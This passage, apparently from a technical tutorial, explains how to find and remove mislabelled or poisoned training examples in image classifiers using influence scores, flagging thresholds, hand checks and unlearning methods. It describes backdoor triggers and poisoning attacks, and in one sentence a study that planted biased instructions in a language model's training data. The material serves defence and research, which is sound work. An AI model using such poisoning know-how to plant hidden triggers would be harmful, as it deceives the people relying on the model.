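The EWC penalty would give the same update here. Each point has a Fisher information of 1, so fitting the 100 clean points with a penalty weighted by N = 1,000 is equivalent to fitting all 1,100 points again. The penalty is meant to stand in for the old training data. The influence function, averaged over the clean points, is 0.4x − 0.08, which gives −0.08 for the average target point and +0.72 for the average harmful one. These values are on a different scale from the loss-change scores, but because the update is small, the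 ratio between the groups is nearly the same, at 9 to 1 compared with about 9.5 to 1.

The scores of all 1,000 training points add up to about +0.3. The total could not have been negative, because the base estimate minimises the total training loss and no update can lower it further. The same applies to a network trained to its minimum. Unless the update leaves every loss unchanged, some examples will have positive scores even if the training data contains nothing harmful, so a positive score by itself is weak evidence that an example is harmful.

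*CoLoR-Filter* (2024), short for conditional loss reduction, uses a similar loss difference to choose training text for language models. It compares the losses of small auxiliary models and keeps the text that fits better after an update on the target data, instead of flagging the text that fits worse. In tests on C4, a large collection of web pages, the results kept improving even when the method selected only one in 64 of the candidate texts. Selections made with small models also worked for training larger ones, of up to 1.2 billion parameters. These results are encouraging for the score as a general tool, but choosing the best texts from a huge pool is easier than finding the bad examples in a small one, because discarding a good text does little harm when millions of others remain. *CoLoR-Filter* leaves open whether ignoring the diversity of the selected texts hurts the method. The same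 concern applies to BIR when the clean set lacks a rare group, such as the barred sevens.

### Choosing which layers to update

The clean-updated model has to learn from the clean set without memorising it. In the digit example, the clean set has 300 images, while a network like Tanno and colleagues' has about 66,000 parameters. With so many parameters, training can bring the loss on the clean images close to zero through changes that have little to do with the errors in the training data. Those changes also raise and lower the losses on training examples, which adds noise to the scores.

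BIR limits this by updating only part of the network. A network is a stack of layers, each transforming the output of the one before it. BIR divides the layers into candidate groups and trains each group for one epoch (one pass through the clean set). It selects the group that reaches the lowest loss and freezes the other layers at their base-model parameters. The best group may well depend on the type of corruption. Wrong labels probably do most damage in the last layers, which turn image features into a class, while damaged pixels probably affect the early layers more.

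The search takes little compute because, with batches of 64, an epoch on 300 images is only five steps per group. But such a short trial favours groups that learn quickly over those that would do better in the end. If BIR measures the loss on the same images it has just trained on, the search also favours groups that memorise quickly. Holding back a few clean images would guard against this but leave a smaller set for scoring.

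The quality of the ranking greatly affects how many of the flagged images are corrupted. Suppose the user of the digit classifier flags the 432 highest-scoring images, the same number as there are corrupted ones, and the scores of corrupted and uncorrupted images follow bell curves of equal width. About 89% of the flagged images would be corrupted at an AUC of 0.99, which BIR reaches on MNIST label errors with 300 clean images. With only 30 clean images, BIR's AUC falls to 0.76, and about 41% would be corrupted. The rest would be uncorrupted, and most of them are probably benign. Huang and colleagues' objection to removal is strongest in such cases.

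These differences in AUC have a large practical effect. Suppose the user of the digit classifier flags the 432 highest-scoring images, which matches the number of corrupted ones. If the scores of corrupted and uncorrupted images follow bell curves of equal width, about 89% of the flagged images would be corrupted at an AUC of 0.99, about 58% at 0.87 and about 34% at 0.7. At 0.7, nearly two thirds of the flagged images would be uncorrupted, and most of these are probably benign. Huang and colleagues' objection to removal is strongest in such cases.

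Adversarial images are more worrying because they did real harm in the same experiments. The alteration may add faint patterns that networks associate with the wrong class. If an image of a plane is labeled "bird" and contains such patterns for "bird", training on clean birds may strengthen the network's response to them. The loss on the altered plane may then not rise, in which case the score would miss it.

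### How far to trust the scores

Zhu and Cangelosi tested how well influence functions predict the effect of changing the training data. They trained networks on 100 random halves of a training set and predicted each network's output on a test image by adding up the influence scores of the examples in its half. They then compared the ranking of the predictions with the ranking of the real outputs. The rank correlation, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for none, was 0.50 on MNIST, 0.47 on images of clothing, 0.46 on flowers and 0.43 on food, each averaged over 2,000 test images.

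These correlations are modest, given that MNIST is about the easiest image dataset. But the test is severe, because it leaves out half the data, while the formula describes a tiny change in weight, and because each correlation is for one test image, while a repair averages over a whole clean set. Some of the disagreement must also come from randomness in training, which no score could predict. The results suggest that influence functions can find groups of examples worth examining, but that a small difference between two scores means little.

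Averaging over many trusted images also helps avoid flagging useful training examples. For a picture of a samosa, the training images with the most harmful influence included gyoza and apple pie. These images look like samosas but belong to other classes, so they make the network less sure of this one prediction while helping it recognise gyoza and apple pie. A score computed from a few failures in a single class could easily flag them. The clean set should contain enough images of similar classes for the score to reflect this benefit.

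Zhu and Cangelosi also searched for mislabelled images without a clean set, using self-influence, the influence of an example on its own loss. A mislabelled image often has high self-influence because nothing else in the data supports its label. They judged 16 of the 20 top-ranked images in the original MNIST training set to be mislabelled or ambiguous. Self-influence is a useful first check for anyone without trusted data, but it is likely to work worse when errors are systematic. In the digit example, about 40% of the training images of a 1 are labelled "7", so each mislabelled 1 has many similar images that support its label. A clean set provides evidence against the whole group at once. Self-influence also cannot distinguish a wrong label from a rare but correct example.

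Adding scores together introduces its own error. Basu, You and Feizi (2019), in *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions*, point out that removing a group can move the best parameters so far that a first-order estimate is no longer accurate. In the one-parameter task, each harmful point has an average influence of 0.72. Adding up the estimates for all 100 predicts that removing them would lower the average loss on clean data by 100 × 0.72/1,000, or 0.072, but the loss falls by only 0.04, from 1.04 to 1.00. The first few removals bring the parameter closer to the true mean, so later ones lower the loss by less. Basu and colleagues add a second-order term for such interactions. For linear models, this improved the correlation with the real effects across groups of different sizes and types. The error matters less when additive scores are used only to rank examples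 than when they are used to predict how much a repair will gain.

Scores also change from one training run to the next, so the same example can look harmful in one run and irrelevant in another. Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues (2025), in *F-INE*, trained a small network on part of MNIST twice, changing only the order of the first two pictures of a 1. One of these pictures had a high influence score when it came first and a much lower one when it came second. When they repeated training with several random seeds, the sets of selected examples overlapped little between runs for influence functions and for two other established methods, TracIn and TRAK.

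They argue that with such randomness there is no unique way to order examples by harm. Suppose removing one example always raises accuracy by 0.1 points, while removing another raises it by 1 point in one run out of ten and otherwise does nothing. The average gain is the same. Someone who can retrain only once should remove the first example, but someone who can train many networks and keep the best would gain more by removing the second.

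Panda and colleagues' own method, f-INE, treats influence as a statistical test of how easily one could tell, from measurements made during training, whether an example was included. At intervals, it compares the gradient on a test example with the gradients of two random batches, only one of which contains the training example. The further apart the two sets of measurements are, the higher the score. Panda and colleagues say this needs a single training run, although their algorithm also trains an auxiliary network alongside the main one to cancel shared trends.

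On a language model, the resulting f-INE scores varied 64% less across three runs than those of LESS, a variant of TracIn, when averaged over all the training examples. f-INE also ranked harmful examples higher. Panda and colleagues had planted instructions biased against Joe Biden in the model's training data, and f-INE ranked more than 60% of them in its top 20%, against 44% for LESS. On MNIST with 20% of the labels wrong, f-INE recovered 3.83% more of the mislabelled images than influence functions and 13.85% more than TRAK, but only 0.05% more than TracIn. Clear label errors probably stand out in almost any run, and instability between runs may matter mostly for examples with small effects.

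Panda and colleagues did not test EWC-influence or BIR, and the problem is somewhat different for repair because the owner wants to fix one particular network. If that network happened to memorise a wrong label that another run would not have memorised, a score that reflects the difference is correct for this network. A similar argument exists for influence functions. Zhu and Cangelosi cite research showing that influence scores disagree with leave-one-out retraining but may still agree with the proximal Bregman response function. This function roughly describes how a trained network would respond to a change in one example's weight if further training kept it close to its present parameters and predictions, which is closer to what a repair does than retraining from scratch.

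The scores should not depend on randomness in the clean update. The order of the batches and the choice of clean images both affect the clean-updated model, but neither is a property of the network under repair. Repeating the update takes little compute, so one can run it several times from the same base model, with a different batch order and a different random subset of the clean set each time, and average the scores. An example that scores high in every repetition is a much better candidate for flagging than one that scores high only once.

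## Deciding which examples to flag

The scores rank the training examples, but a repair also needs a cut-off, because it treats the examples above it differently from those below. In practice, a cut-off of zero usually flags far too many examples. Zero seems natural because a positive loss-change score means that training on the clean set made the network fit the example worse, and the algorithm that Tanno and colleagues print returns every example with a positive score.

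### Why zero flags too many examples

The one-parameter task from the previous section has 900 target points with mean 0 and 100 harmful points with mean 2. The base estimate is 0.2, and adding 100 clean points lowers it to about 0.182. This raises the loss on every point closer to the old estimate than to the new one, which means every point above about 0.19. A threshold of zero on the change in loss therefore flags about 382 target points and 96 harmful ones, a precision of 20%, compared with 10% for picking points at random.

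Deleting any one of those 382 points would help a little, as the score indicates, because the base estimate is too high and each point pulls it higher. But refitting without all 478 flagged points gives an estimate of about −0.68, more than three times as far from the true mean as the base estimate. Flagging only the 100 highest scores catches about 61 harmful points and 39 target points, and deleting those gives about −0.05, which is nearly right. The cut-off can therefore determine whether the same ranking improves the estimate or makes it much worse.

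Huang and colleagues report similar counts for a real network. They planted label errors in 7,200 of 45,000 CIFAR-10 training images. A threshold of zero flagged 23,955 images, so at least 16,755 of those had correct labels and precision was at most 30%. Raising the threshold to log(1.05), about 0.049, reduced the flagged set to 9,952 images and raised the highest possible precision to 72%.

Since the loss is −log p, the score is the logarithm of the ratio of the given label's old probability to its new one. It exceeds the threshold, log(1.05), when the old probability is more than 1.05 times the new one. A fall from 0.90 to 0.85 is enough, but a fall from 0.90 to 0.86 is not. Because only the ratio matters, a fall from 0.020 to 0.019 is also enough, even though the probability was already low and barely changed.

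A fixed nonzero threshold does not carry over well from one repair to another, because the size of the scores depends on how far the clean update moves the network. In the one-parameter task with 100 clean points, a threshold of log(1.05) flags about 124 points, more than half of them harmful. With 50 clean points, the update is about half as large and the same threshold flags about 25. Training for longer on the clean set would make the update larger, so the threshold would flag more points. A threshold of zero at least avoids this problem, because the midpoint between the two estimates hardly moves.

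### Flagging a fixed number

In their main experiments, Huang and colleagues told every method the true number of corrupted examples, and each method flagged that many. This is a fair way to compare rankings, but a practitioner does not know the number, so the methods would probably do worse in use. Tanno and colleagues also flagged the K highest-scoring examples in their experiments instead of following their printed rule. When they compared treatments, for instance, they removed the top 15%.

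The digit example, with 432 mislabelled images, shows roughly how much harm a wrong guess does. The table again assumes an AUC of 0.99 and scores that follow bell curves of equal width.

| Images flagged | Mislabelled | Correctly labelled | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 216 | 215 | 1 | over 99% | 50% |
| 432 | 386 | 46 | 89% | 89% |
| 864 | 429 | 435 | 50% | 99% |

Guessing twice the true number of mislabelled images adds only 43 of them to the flagged set, along with 389 correctly labelled images. Guessing half the true number leaves half the errors in place, but almost every flagged image is a real error. If the flagged images will be removed, the low guess is usually safer.

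One can estimate the number of mislabeled examples by checking a random sample of the training data. If 32 of 200 randomly chosen digits have wrong labels, the estimated error rate is 16%, with a 95% interval from about 12% to 22%. In a training set of 2,700, that means about 310 to 590 errors, which is a wide range but narrow enough to rule out the worst guesses.

Precision, the share of flagged examples that are corrupted, also depends on how common corrupted examples are. Suppose a detector catches 95% of corrupted examples and wrongly flags 5% of the others. If 16% of the data is corrupted, precision is 78%. If only 1.5% is corrupted, precision falls to 22% with the same detector. *Towards A Proactive ML Approach for Detecting Backdoor Poison Samples* (2022), a paper on finding planted examples, sets two conflicting goals for a detector, to catch as many poisoned examples as possible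 and to discard few clean ones. It also includes a third goal, that the detector work across different attacks and datasets.

High recall is not always necessary. According to the same paper, some defences isolate only a portion of the poisoned examples and use them to counteract the backdoor during training. A user who needs a few reliable examples of an error can set a strict cut-off, even though it misses most of the others.

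### Finding the cut-off by experiment

A cutoff of zero can also fail in the other direction. *On the Inflation of KNN-Shapley Value* (Yang, Yue and colleagues, 2024) studies KNN-Shapley, a score that is negative for harmful examples. It is based on the Shapley value from game theory, which averages how much an example improves performance when added to each possible subset of the training data. Computing this exactly for a neural network would require training it an impossible number of times, so KNN-Shapley uses a simpler classifier that labels each input according to the K most similar training examples.

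They sorted 10,000 sentences from SST-2, a collection of text labelled as positive or negative, by their KNN-Shapley values. They split the ranking into 20 equal groups and removed each group in turn to see whether accuracy rose. Only 1,452 sentences had negative values, but another 4,548 with positive values were in groups whose removal also helped. Removing the sentences with negative values raised accuracy from 72.7% to 81.6%, and removing the other 4,548 as well raised it to 89.8%.

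They suggest this happens because very small subsets inflate the values. If a subset has fewer than K examples, adding a correctly labelled example raises the measured performance, but adding a mislabelled one leaves it unchanged instead of lowering it. Their corrected version uses only subsets that contain nearly all the data. Averaged over nine datasets, this reduced the share of harmful examples on the wrong side of the threshold from 56% to 10%. The best cut-off for the uncorrected values differed by a factor of about 45 between datasets, so a cut-off tuned on one dataset is a poor guide to another.

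The loss-change score is biased in the opposite direction, so their correction does not apply to it, but their experiment still does. The owner of a network can split the ranking into groups, fine-tune the base model without each group in turn, and compare the results on trusted validation images. Removing one group can help even when removing several would overshoot, as in the one-parameter task, so the owner also needs to test removing the whole flagged set.

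With 20 groups of 135 digits and 200 validation images, a one-point difference in accuracy is two images, which could easily be chance. Using fewer groups helps, as does comparing the average loss on the validation images, because the loss can change even when every prediction stays the same.

But the loss is only a stand-in for performance, and Terashita, Ohashi and Hara (2025), in *Data Cleansing for GANs*, describe why it can be a bad one for generative adversarial networks (GANs). A GAN trains a generator to produce realistic images and a discriminator to tell them from real ones. The generator's loss depends heavily on how good the discriminator is, so a lower loss does not always mean better images. They therefore estimate how removing each training example would change a separate measure of image quality. Removing the examples they estimated to be harmful improved the generated images.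 A classifier's loss is more closely related to its accuracy, but a training example can still raise the loss by making correct predictions less confident without changing any of them. An owner who cares only about accuracy may not want to remove such an example.

### Harmless corruption and benign examples with high scores

The number of corrupted examples, even if known, can be the wrong number to flag. In the experiment with random image noise, where the noisy images did little harm, Tanno and colleagues removed the top 1,000 images on MNIST, roughly three times the number of noisy ones. Of the methods they compared, removing the images ranked highest by EWC-influence gave the best accuracy on the failures, and its accuracy on the other test images was similar to that of the other methods.

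When a method flags images that nobody corrupted, only a test of the repaired network can show whether they are harmful.

Among benign examples, hard ones are the most likely to get high scores. If the network gives a clear picture a probability of 0.999, a small update will hardly change that probability. An ambiguous picture at 0.50 may drop to 0.45 because training on the clean set slightly shifted the boundary between two classes. That is a drop by a factor of 1.11, enough to pass the log(1.05) threshold. Averaging over several clean updates removes part of this problem, since the next update, with a different batch order, might shift the boundary the other way.

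Yang and colleagues found something similar with their own score on CIFAR-10 after giving 30% of the images wrong labels. Most of the mislabelled images had negative scores, but so did some correctly labelled ones. The examples Yang and colleagues show of these have dark backgrounds that make the subject hard to recognise. These images might be worth keeping if the network will be used on dark photographs. A few mislabelled images had slightly positive scores, so a cut-off that kept all the dark photographs would also miss some errors.

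Rare examples are a more serious problem because every repetition with the same clean set would give them about the same score, so averaging does not help. Suppose the clean set has no barred sevens, and training on it lowers the average probability of "7" for them from 0.80 to 0.70. Their scores are about 0.13, above the threshold of log(1.05) but far below the 1.10 of the mislabelled 1 in the earlier example. A stricter threshold would spare the barred sevens, as would adding a few of them to the clean set. If benign rare groups usually score in this middle range, it is the most important part of the ranking to inspect by hand.

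### Backdoor examples

Comparing an example's loss before and after a clean update works only if the example conflicts with the clean data, and a backdoor example may not. Suppose an attacker puts a small white square in the corner of 40 digits and labels them all "7". The base model learns to predict "7" from the square and gives that label a probability of 0.99. None of the clean images has a square, so training on them doesn't directly teach the network to unlearn the rule. If the probability drifts down to 0.97, it has fallen by a factor of only 1.02, and BIR with a threshold of log(1.05) does not flag the image.

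Accuracy on clean images does not reveal a backdoor either. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023) reports an attack that altered 1.5% of the CIFAR-10 training images and their labels. The network classified 86.64% of ordinary test images correctly but only 19.90% of images carrying the trigger, the mark that activates the backdoor. In a sense the score is correct here, because it estimates damage to predictions on clean data and these examples do almost none.

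The same paper argues that without assumptions about the data, nobody can distinguish a trigger from an ordinary strong feature. For example, a bar through the stem of a seven and a white square in the corner are both small marks that predict "7", and both may be missing from the clean set. The training data alone does not show that the bar is a real part of how some people write sevens. The paper proves that its detector works under two assumptions, which its experiments check for each type of attack.

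Other detectors compare the training examples with the clean set directly. In *LAVA*, Just, Kang and colleagues (2023) measure the distance between the whole training set and the clean set, taking both images and labels into account. An example's score is the rate at which this distance would grow if the example had more weight. The score doesn't depend on whether a particular network unlearns anything, so it can in principle catch a backdoor image whose contents look wrong for its label. The paper reports large improvements over existing data-valuation methods in tests that included backdoors and other poisoning.

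Zero is no better a threshold for this score than for BIR's. Just and colleagues subtract the average rate of all the other examples from each example's rate, so the scores add up to zero. Unless every score is zero, some examples will have positive scores even in a clean training set.

According to *SAGE*, a detector that relies only on clean examples is also limited because it has to treat every departure from normal data as suspect. Known poisoned examples indicate which departures matter. *SAGE* first trains a network on a separate dataset to place similar images close together. It then gives each training image a score between 0 and 1 by taking a weighted average over the verified images, counting poisoned ones as 1 and clean ones as 0. The verified images most similar to the training image get the most weight.

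On CIFAR-10, SAGE worked well against attacks without a trigger, which aim to make the network misclassify one particular image. In every such test, it found at least 480 of the 500 poisoned images while discarding fewer than 1,000 of the 50,000 training images. Up to about half of the discarded images may have been clean, but losing 500 clean images does little damage. Against backdoors, the only competing method that blocked attacks significantly better than SAGE discarded so much data that accuracy fell below 50%. The balance of classes among the verified clean images mattered more than the number of images.

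These results depend on finding some poisoned examples first and on keeping them out of the clean set. Ordinary mistakes can also do harm. According to *How to Sift Out a Clean Data Subset*, 20 wrong labels in the clean set could lower accuracy by about 10% for a method that uses trusted examples to train on noisy labels.

If a user suspects deliberate tampering, a low loss-change score is therefore not good evidence that an example is safe. The score is still a sensible way to find accidental label errors, because those do conflict with clean data.

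### Checking the flagged set by hand

Before treating any examples, the owner should check a random sample of the flagged ones. Checking the highest-scoring examples instead would make precision seem too high, because they are the most obvious errors. It also helps to mix in some unflagged images and hide both the flags and the given labels, so that they don't influence the checker's judgment of what each image shows.

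Suppose the cut-off in the digit example flags 600 images, and 65 of 100 sampled ones have wrong labels. If p is the share of wrong labels in a sample of n, an approximate 95% interval for the precision is

p ± 1.96 √(p(1 − p)/n)

which gives 65% plus or minus 9 points. About 390 of the 600 flagged images would then be mislabelled. The formula breaks down when the sample contains no errors or nothing else. If all 100 sampled images are mislabelled, for example, precision could still be as low as about 97%.

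A sample of the unflagged images shows roughly how many errors the method missed. If 2 of 100 are mislabelled, the best estimate for the 2,100 unflagged images is 42 errors, which would put recall at about 90%. However, the 95% interval runs from about 5 errors to about 150, so recall could be anywhere from 72% to 99%. A larger sample is worthwhile because each image in the sample of 100 represents 21 unflagged images.

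The sample can also help set the cut-off. One can divide the ranking into bands by score and inspect about 30 images from each, instead of drawing 100 from the whole flagged set. If 28 of 30 are wrong in the top band, 20 in the next and 4 in the third, the cut-off for removal probably belongs near the end of the second band. This does not require knowing the total number of errors, and it shows what kinds of benign examples lie near the cut-off.

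The next check is to compare flag rates between classes. Suppose the method flags 45% of the images labelled 1, 6, 7 or 9, 20% of those labelled 4, and about 4% of the rest. The 45% is expected, since about 40% of those labels are wrong. The 20% needs an explanation, because nobody swapped the labels of the 4s. Some may have errors that the owner did not know about, or the clean set may lack a common way of writing a 4. Looking at 20 of the flagged 4s should be enough to tell which. Another useful check is how many examples of each class would remain after the treatment, since removing many from one class gives the others more weight in training.

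The owner should count flagged examples separately for each known group within a class, such as barred sevens. If the method flags 20 of 27 barred sevens, the overall flag rate for sevens will hardly rise.

After these checks, the owner can decide whether to repair the network. If wrong labels are about as common in the flagged set as in a random sample of the training data, the scores are not useful for finding errors, and it makes sense to collect a larger or more varied clean set. In the digit example, the flagged set's error rate of 65% is about four times the overall rate of 16%, so the scores are clearly useful. With BIR's threshold of zero on CIFAR-10, the ratio was less than two. The flagged set may also be small enough to correct by hand. At five seconds per image, checking 600 digits takes 50 minutes, while checking BIR's 9,952 flagged CIFAR-10 images would take about 14 hours,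 and checking the 23,955 above zero would take about 33 hours.

Manual checking works only for errors that people can see. *SAGE* reports that 48 professional annotators inspected images from 16 attacks and missed over 86% of the correctly labeled poisoned images whose pixels an attacker had changed slightly. That is close to chance, so if tampering is possible, a sample of flagged images that all look fine is not evidence that the flagged images are benign.

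## Removing the influence of flagged examples

The goal of removal is to turn the base model into the network that training would have produced without the flagged examples. The four standard methods range from a full training run to a single parameter update. They all assume that the flagged set contains everything that should be removed, which is rarely true.

### Retraining and its cheaper substitutes

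Retraining deletes the flagged examples, starts from new random parameters and trains as before. Suppose the owner of the digit classifier flags 600 images, about 390 of them mislabelled, as in the hand check described earlier. About 42 of the remaining 2,100 images are then mislabelled, so the share of wrong labels falls from 16% to 2%. But most of the flagged images are labelled 1, 6, 7 or 9. Only about 150 images would be left for each of those labels, compared with about 250 for each of the other digits, so the new network would be biased towards the other digits unless the owner gave those four classes more weight.

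Fine-tuning on the remaining data uses the same 2,100 images but starts from the base model, so it needs fewer steps and stays closer to the original network. It relies on forgetting, as updates for the remaining examples gradually overwrite what the network learned from the flagged ones. This works well if the remaining examples contradict the flagged ones, as correctly labelled 1s contradict a 1 labelled "7". It works less well if the base model has memorised its training data and its loss on the remaining images is already near zero. The gradients from those images are then tiny, and the memorised errors can survive.

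The other two methods train on the flagged examples in reverse. As in the derivation of EWC-influence, removing the flagged set C divides the posterior by p(C | θ), which adds the loss on C to the log posterior. So the new parameters should have a high loss on the flagged examples while remaining plausible given the original training.

Guo and co-authors proposed a one-step version in *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models* (2019). Tanno and colleagues write it as

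θ_new = θ̂ + γJ⁻¹∇L(C, θ̂)

where θ̂ is the base model, J the Fisher information matrix, L(C, θ̂) the total loss on the flagged examples and γ the step size. This is the influence function's estimate of how far the minimum moves, applied to the network instead of used as a score. It needs only one gradient on the flagged examples, but multiplying that gradient by J⁻¹ is as difficult here as it was for scoring.

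EWC-deletion, Tanno and colleagues' own method, searches for the parameters that maximise

L(C, θ) − (N/2)(θ − θ̂)ᵀ J (θ − θ̂)

where N is the number of training examples. The first term rewards a higher loss on the flagged examples, and the second is the penalty from EWC-influence. The Newton update is roughly the first step of this search.

In the one-parameter task, the later steps reduce the error left by the first. The base estimate is 0.2, and retraining without the 100 harmful points gives 0. A Newton update with γ = 1/N gives 0.02. It falls slightly short because it uses the pull of the harmful points at 0.2, where they are on average 1.8 away, and their pull grows as the estimate moves away from them. Recalculating the pull at 0.02 and starting again from 0.2 gives 0.002. Further repetitions approach 0, which is also the exact solution of the EWC objective. This matches retraining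 exactly only because the loss in this task is quadratic.

EWC-deletion has two weaknesses in a real network. First, cross-entropy loss has no upper limit and a parameter with a Fisher value of zero has no penalty, so the search can keep moving such a parameter without limit, and the result depends on when the search stops. Second, raising the loss doesn't teach the network the right answer. For a picture of a 1 labelled "7", it lowers the probability of "7" without indicating which of the other nine digits should become more likely.

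| Method | Use of flagged examples | Use of remaining data | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | None | Every pass | A full training run |
| Fine-tuning | None | Every pass | Part of a training run |
| Newton update | One gradient | Only to estimate J | One step, plus approximating J⁻¹ |
| EWC-deletion | Repeated training | Only to estimate J | A short training run on the flagged set |

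### Tanno and colleagues' comparison

Tanno and colleagues compared three of these methods on MNIST and CIFAR-10 with planted label errors. They ranked the training examples by EWC-influence and removed the influence of the top 15% by fine-tuning on the rest, by the Newton update, or by EWC-deletion. They measured accuracy on the failures and on the test images the base model had classified correctly. Stronger deletion tends to repair more failures but damage more of the other predictions, so they ran the Newton update and EWC-deletion at several strengths and plotted the two accuracies against each other.

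On MNIST, EWC-deletion gave a considerably better trade-off than the Newton update and came much closer to fine-tuning, which Tanno and colleagues treat as an upper bound on what deletion can achieve. On CIFAR-10 the difference was smaller. EWC-deletion's best accuracy on the failures was 5% higher, while the Newton update's best accuracy on the remaining test images was less than 1% higher.

These results took some tuning. Accuracy on the query failures determined when both deletion methods stopped, so the failures used to score the repair also influenced it. The Bayesian argument may explain the form of the method, but Tanno and colleagues chose the strength of the EWC penalty by trial and error. They replaced the factor N/2, which is about 1,350 for 2,700 digits, with values between 20 and 100. If they summed the loss over the flagged examples, as the formula does, the penalty was at least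 13 times weaker than the derivation requires.

Fine-tuning on the remaining data should be the default for most repairs, because it was the best of the three methods and anyone who has just scored every training example still has the data. The deletion methods make more sense when the training set is too large to go through again.

### When some corrupted examples are missed

Most removal methods come from machine unlearning, the study of how to remove the effect of chosen data from a trained network. It was originally meant for privacy requests, in which a person asks a company to delete their records. The company knows exactly which records those are, and the ideal result is a network retrained without them. Repair differs because some corrupted examples usually go unflagged, so retraining without the flagged ones would still include corrupted data.

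*Corrective Machine Unlearning* (Goel, Prabhu and colleagues, 2024) defined this as a separate problem, in which a developer has a trained network and has found only some of the manipulated examples. Given the network, the training data and the examples found, a method should raise accuracy on the inputs that the manipulation affects and preserve accuracy on all others. A good method needs only a small share of the manipulated examples to come close to the results of retraining without any of them.

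They tested two manipulations on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes. In the poisoning test, they took 500 training images (1% of the total), turned 0.3% of each image's pixels white in the bottom right, and relabelled the images as class zero. In the confusion test, they swapped the labels of half the images in two similar classes, cats and dogs in CIFAR-10 and maples and oaks in CIFAR-100. They gave each method between 10% and 100% of the manipulated images, and repeated everything with three random seeds.

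Retraining was the best method when developers had removed every manipulated image. In the poisoning test, however, it did not help when they had found less than 80% of the poisoned images. Even at 80%, the 100 poisoned images left among some 50,000 were enough for the new network to learn the backdoor. In the confusion test, the results of retraining improved steadily as developers removed more of the swapped images.

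The difference probably comes from the remaining data. No clean image has the white pixels, so there are no correctly labelled examples of them to offset the few poisoned images that are left. The confusion test does have correctly labelled cats, so removing each swapped cat raises the share of correct labels. The digit example resembles the confusion test. Finding only half of its 432 swapped images would still reduce the share of wrong labels among the four affected digits from 40% to 25%, so incomplete removal should partly repair the network.

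Besides retraining and fine-tuning, Goel and colleagues tested three methods from the unlearning literature:

- Scrub alternates between pushing the network's outputs on the flagged examples away from their old values and training on the remaining data.
- Bad Teacher trains the network to imitate a randomly initialised network on the flagged examples and the original network on the rest.
- Selective Synaptic Dampening (SSD) does no training. It uses the Fisher information to find parameters that matter much more to the flagged examples than to the others, and shrinks them.

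The table gives each method's average running time and its effect, in percentage points, on CIFAR-10 accuracy for inputs that the manipulation does not affect.

| Method | Minutes | Change after poisoning | Change after confusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | 49.93 | +0.75 | +0.44 |
| Fine-tuning | 10.52 | +0.97 | +0.79 |
| Scrub | 16.86 | +0.69 | −3.27 |
| Bad Teacher | 33.19 | +0.29 | +0.23 |
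| SSD | 1.80 | −8.94 | −1.63 |

SSD was the only method that removed the backdoor from these networks with just 10% of the poisoned images, and it was by far the fastest. But it lowered accuracy on ordinary images by almost nine points and did not help with the confused classes. Goel and colleagues attribute the difference to where the network stores each error. After poisoning, a few parameters were up to about 800 times as important to the flagged images as to the rest, so SSD could single them out. After label swaps, no parameter's ratio reached 200, which suggests that the confusion is spread over many parameters that the network also uses for correct predictions.

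A further test used PCam, a set of tissue images with and without tumours. Scrub did much better there, even when developers had found few of the poisoned images. With only two classes, moving away from the wrong label means moving towards the right one. This supports the earlier concern about EWC-deletion, which also pushes the network away from a label without pushing it towards another.

Two of the study's assumptions limit how far its results apply to BIR's flagged sets. The first is that the examples found are a random sample of the manipulated ones, as they would be if a developer carefully inspected a random part of the data. A loss-change score instead finds the examples that conflict most with the clean set and misses the less obvious ones. The second is that every flagged example is manipulated, and Goel and colleagues leave false positives to future work. Their rule for choosing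 settings depends on this assumption because it favours settings that change the model's predictions on flagged examples. If a third of those examples are correctly labelled digits, the rule partly favours settings that cause new mistakes.

Later work has had mixed results. Newatia, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning*, cite *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, by Pawelczyk and co-authors, as evidence that existing methods fail against adversarial corruption and large-scale poisoning. Their own method, RELOAD, works in three stages:

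1. Subtract the gradient on the remaining data from the gradient on all the data, which leaves the gradient on the flagged examples. Take one step that raises the loss on them.
2. Find the parameters whose gradient on the flagged examples is small relative to their gradient on all the data, and reset these to random values.
3. Fine-tune on the remaining data.

The second stage assumes that a small gradient means the parameter has already adapted to the flagged examples. It could also mean that the parameter has nothing to do with them, so the method may reset some parameters needlessly and depend on fine-tuning to restore them. Still, with only ten of 100 poisoned CIFAR-10 images flagged, RELOAD reached high accuracy on the affected inputs. Surprisingly, fine-tuning on data that includes the other 90 does not bring the backdoor back, perhaps because it ends before the network can relearn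 such a rare pattern. On CIFAR-100, Bad Teacher did better against poisoning but needed much more computation.

### Undoing examples or removing a behaviour

Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026) argue in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* that researchers have used "unlearning" for two goals. Untraining aims for a network that is statistically indistinguishable from one trained by the same procedure without the examples to forget. Unlearning aims for a network that is indistinguishable from one trained without any of the examples that show the same behaviour, although the method is given only the examples to forget. The two goals coincide when the examples to forget include every training example of the behaviour.

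Untraining and unlearning can differ greatly when S contains only some of the examples behind a behaviour. Suppose S is a single 1 labelled "7" in the digit example. A network trained without it would still learn the same confusion from hundreds of other swapped images, so untraining should change almost nothing, while unlearning should remove the whole confusion between 1 and 7. Triantafillou and colleagues class the removal of known mislabelled examples as untraining, and corrective unlearning as unlearning. On this view, retraining in the poisoning test successfully achieved untraining, but the goal should have been unlearning.

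A repair mostly needs unlearning, because the network's owner wants it to stop confusing 1s with 7s even if the method missed some swapped images. But unlearning is risky when the flagged set includes good examples. About 210 of the 600 flagged digits have correct labels, and a method that generalises from them may make the network worse at reading ordinary digits. Untraining those 210 usually does less harm because similar images remain in the data, except for rare groups such as the barred sevens, where few similar images are left.

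The best threshold for flagging examples depends on the removal method. A method that generalises from flagged examples to other errors can work from a small flagged set, so a strict threshold that finds half the errors with almost no false alarms suits it, provided that the highest-scoring errors resemble the others. Fine-tuning on the remaining data cannot generalise this way, so it needs a looser threshold that catches more of the errors.

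The distinction also matters for testing. Privacy researchers often check whether an attacker can tell that a deleted example was once in the training data. Passing that test is weak evidence that a repair worked, since the network may still have the behaviour it learned from the example. A repaired network also doesn't have to match a retrained one, and it is better if the repaired network is more accurate.

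### Subtracting a backdoor from the parameters

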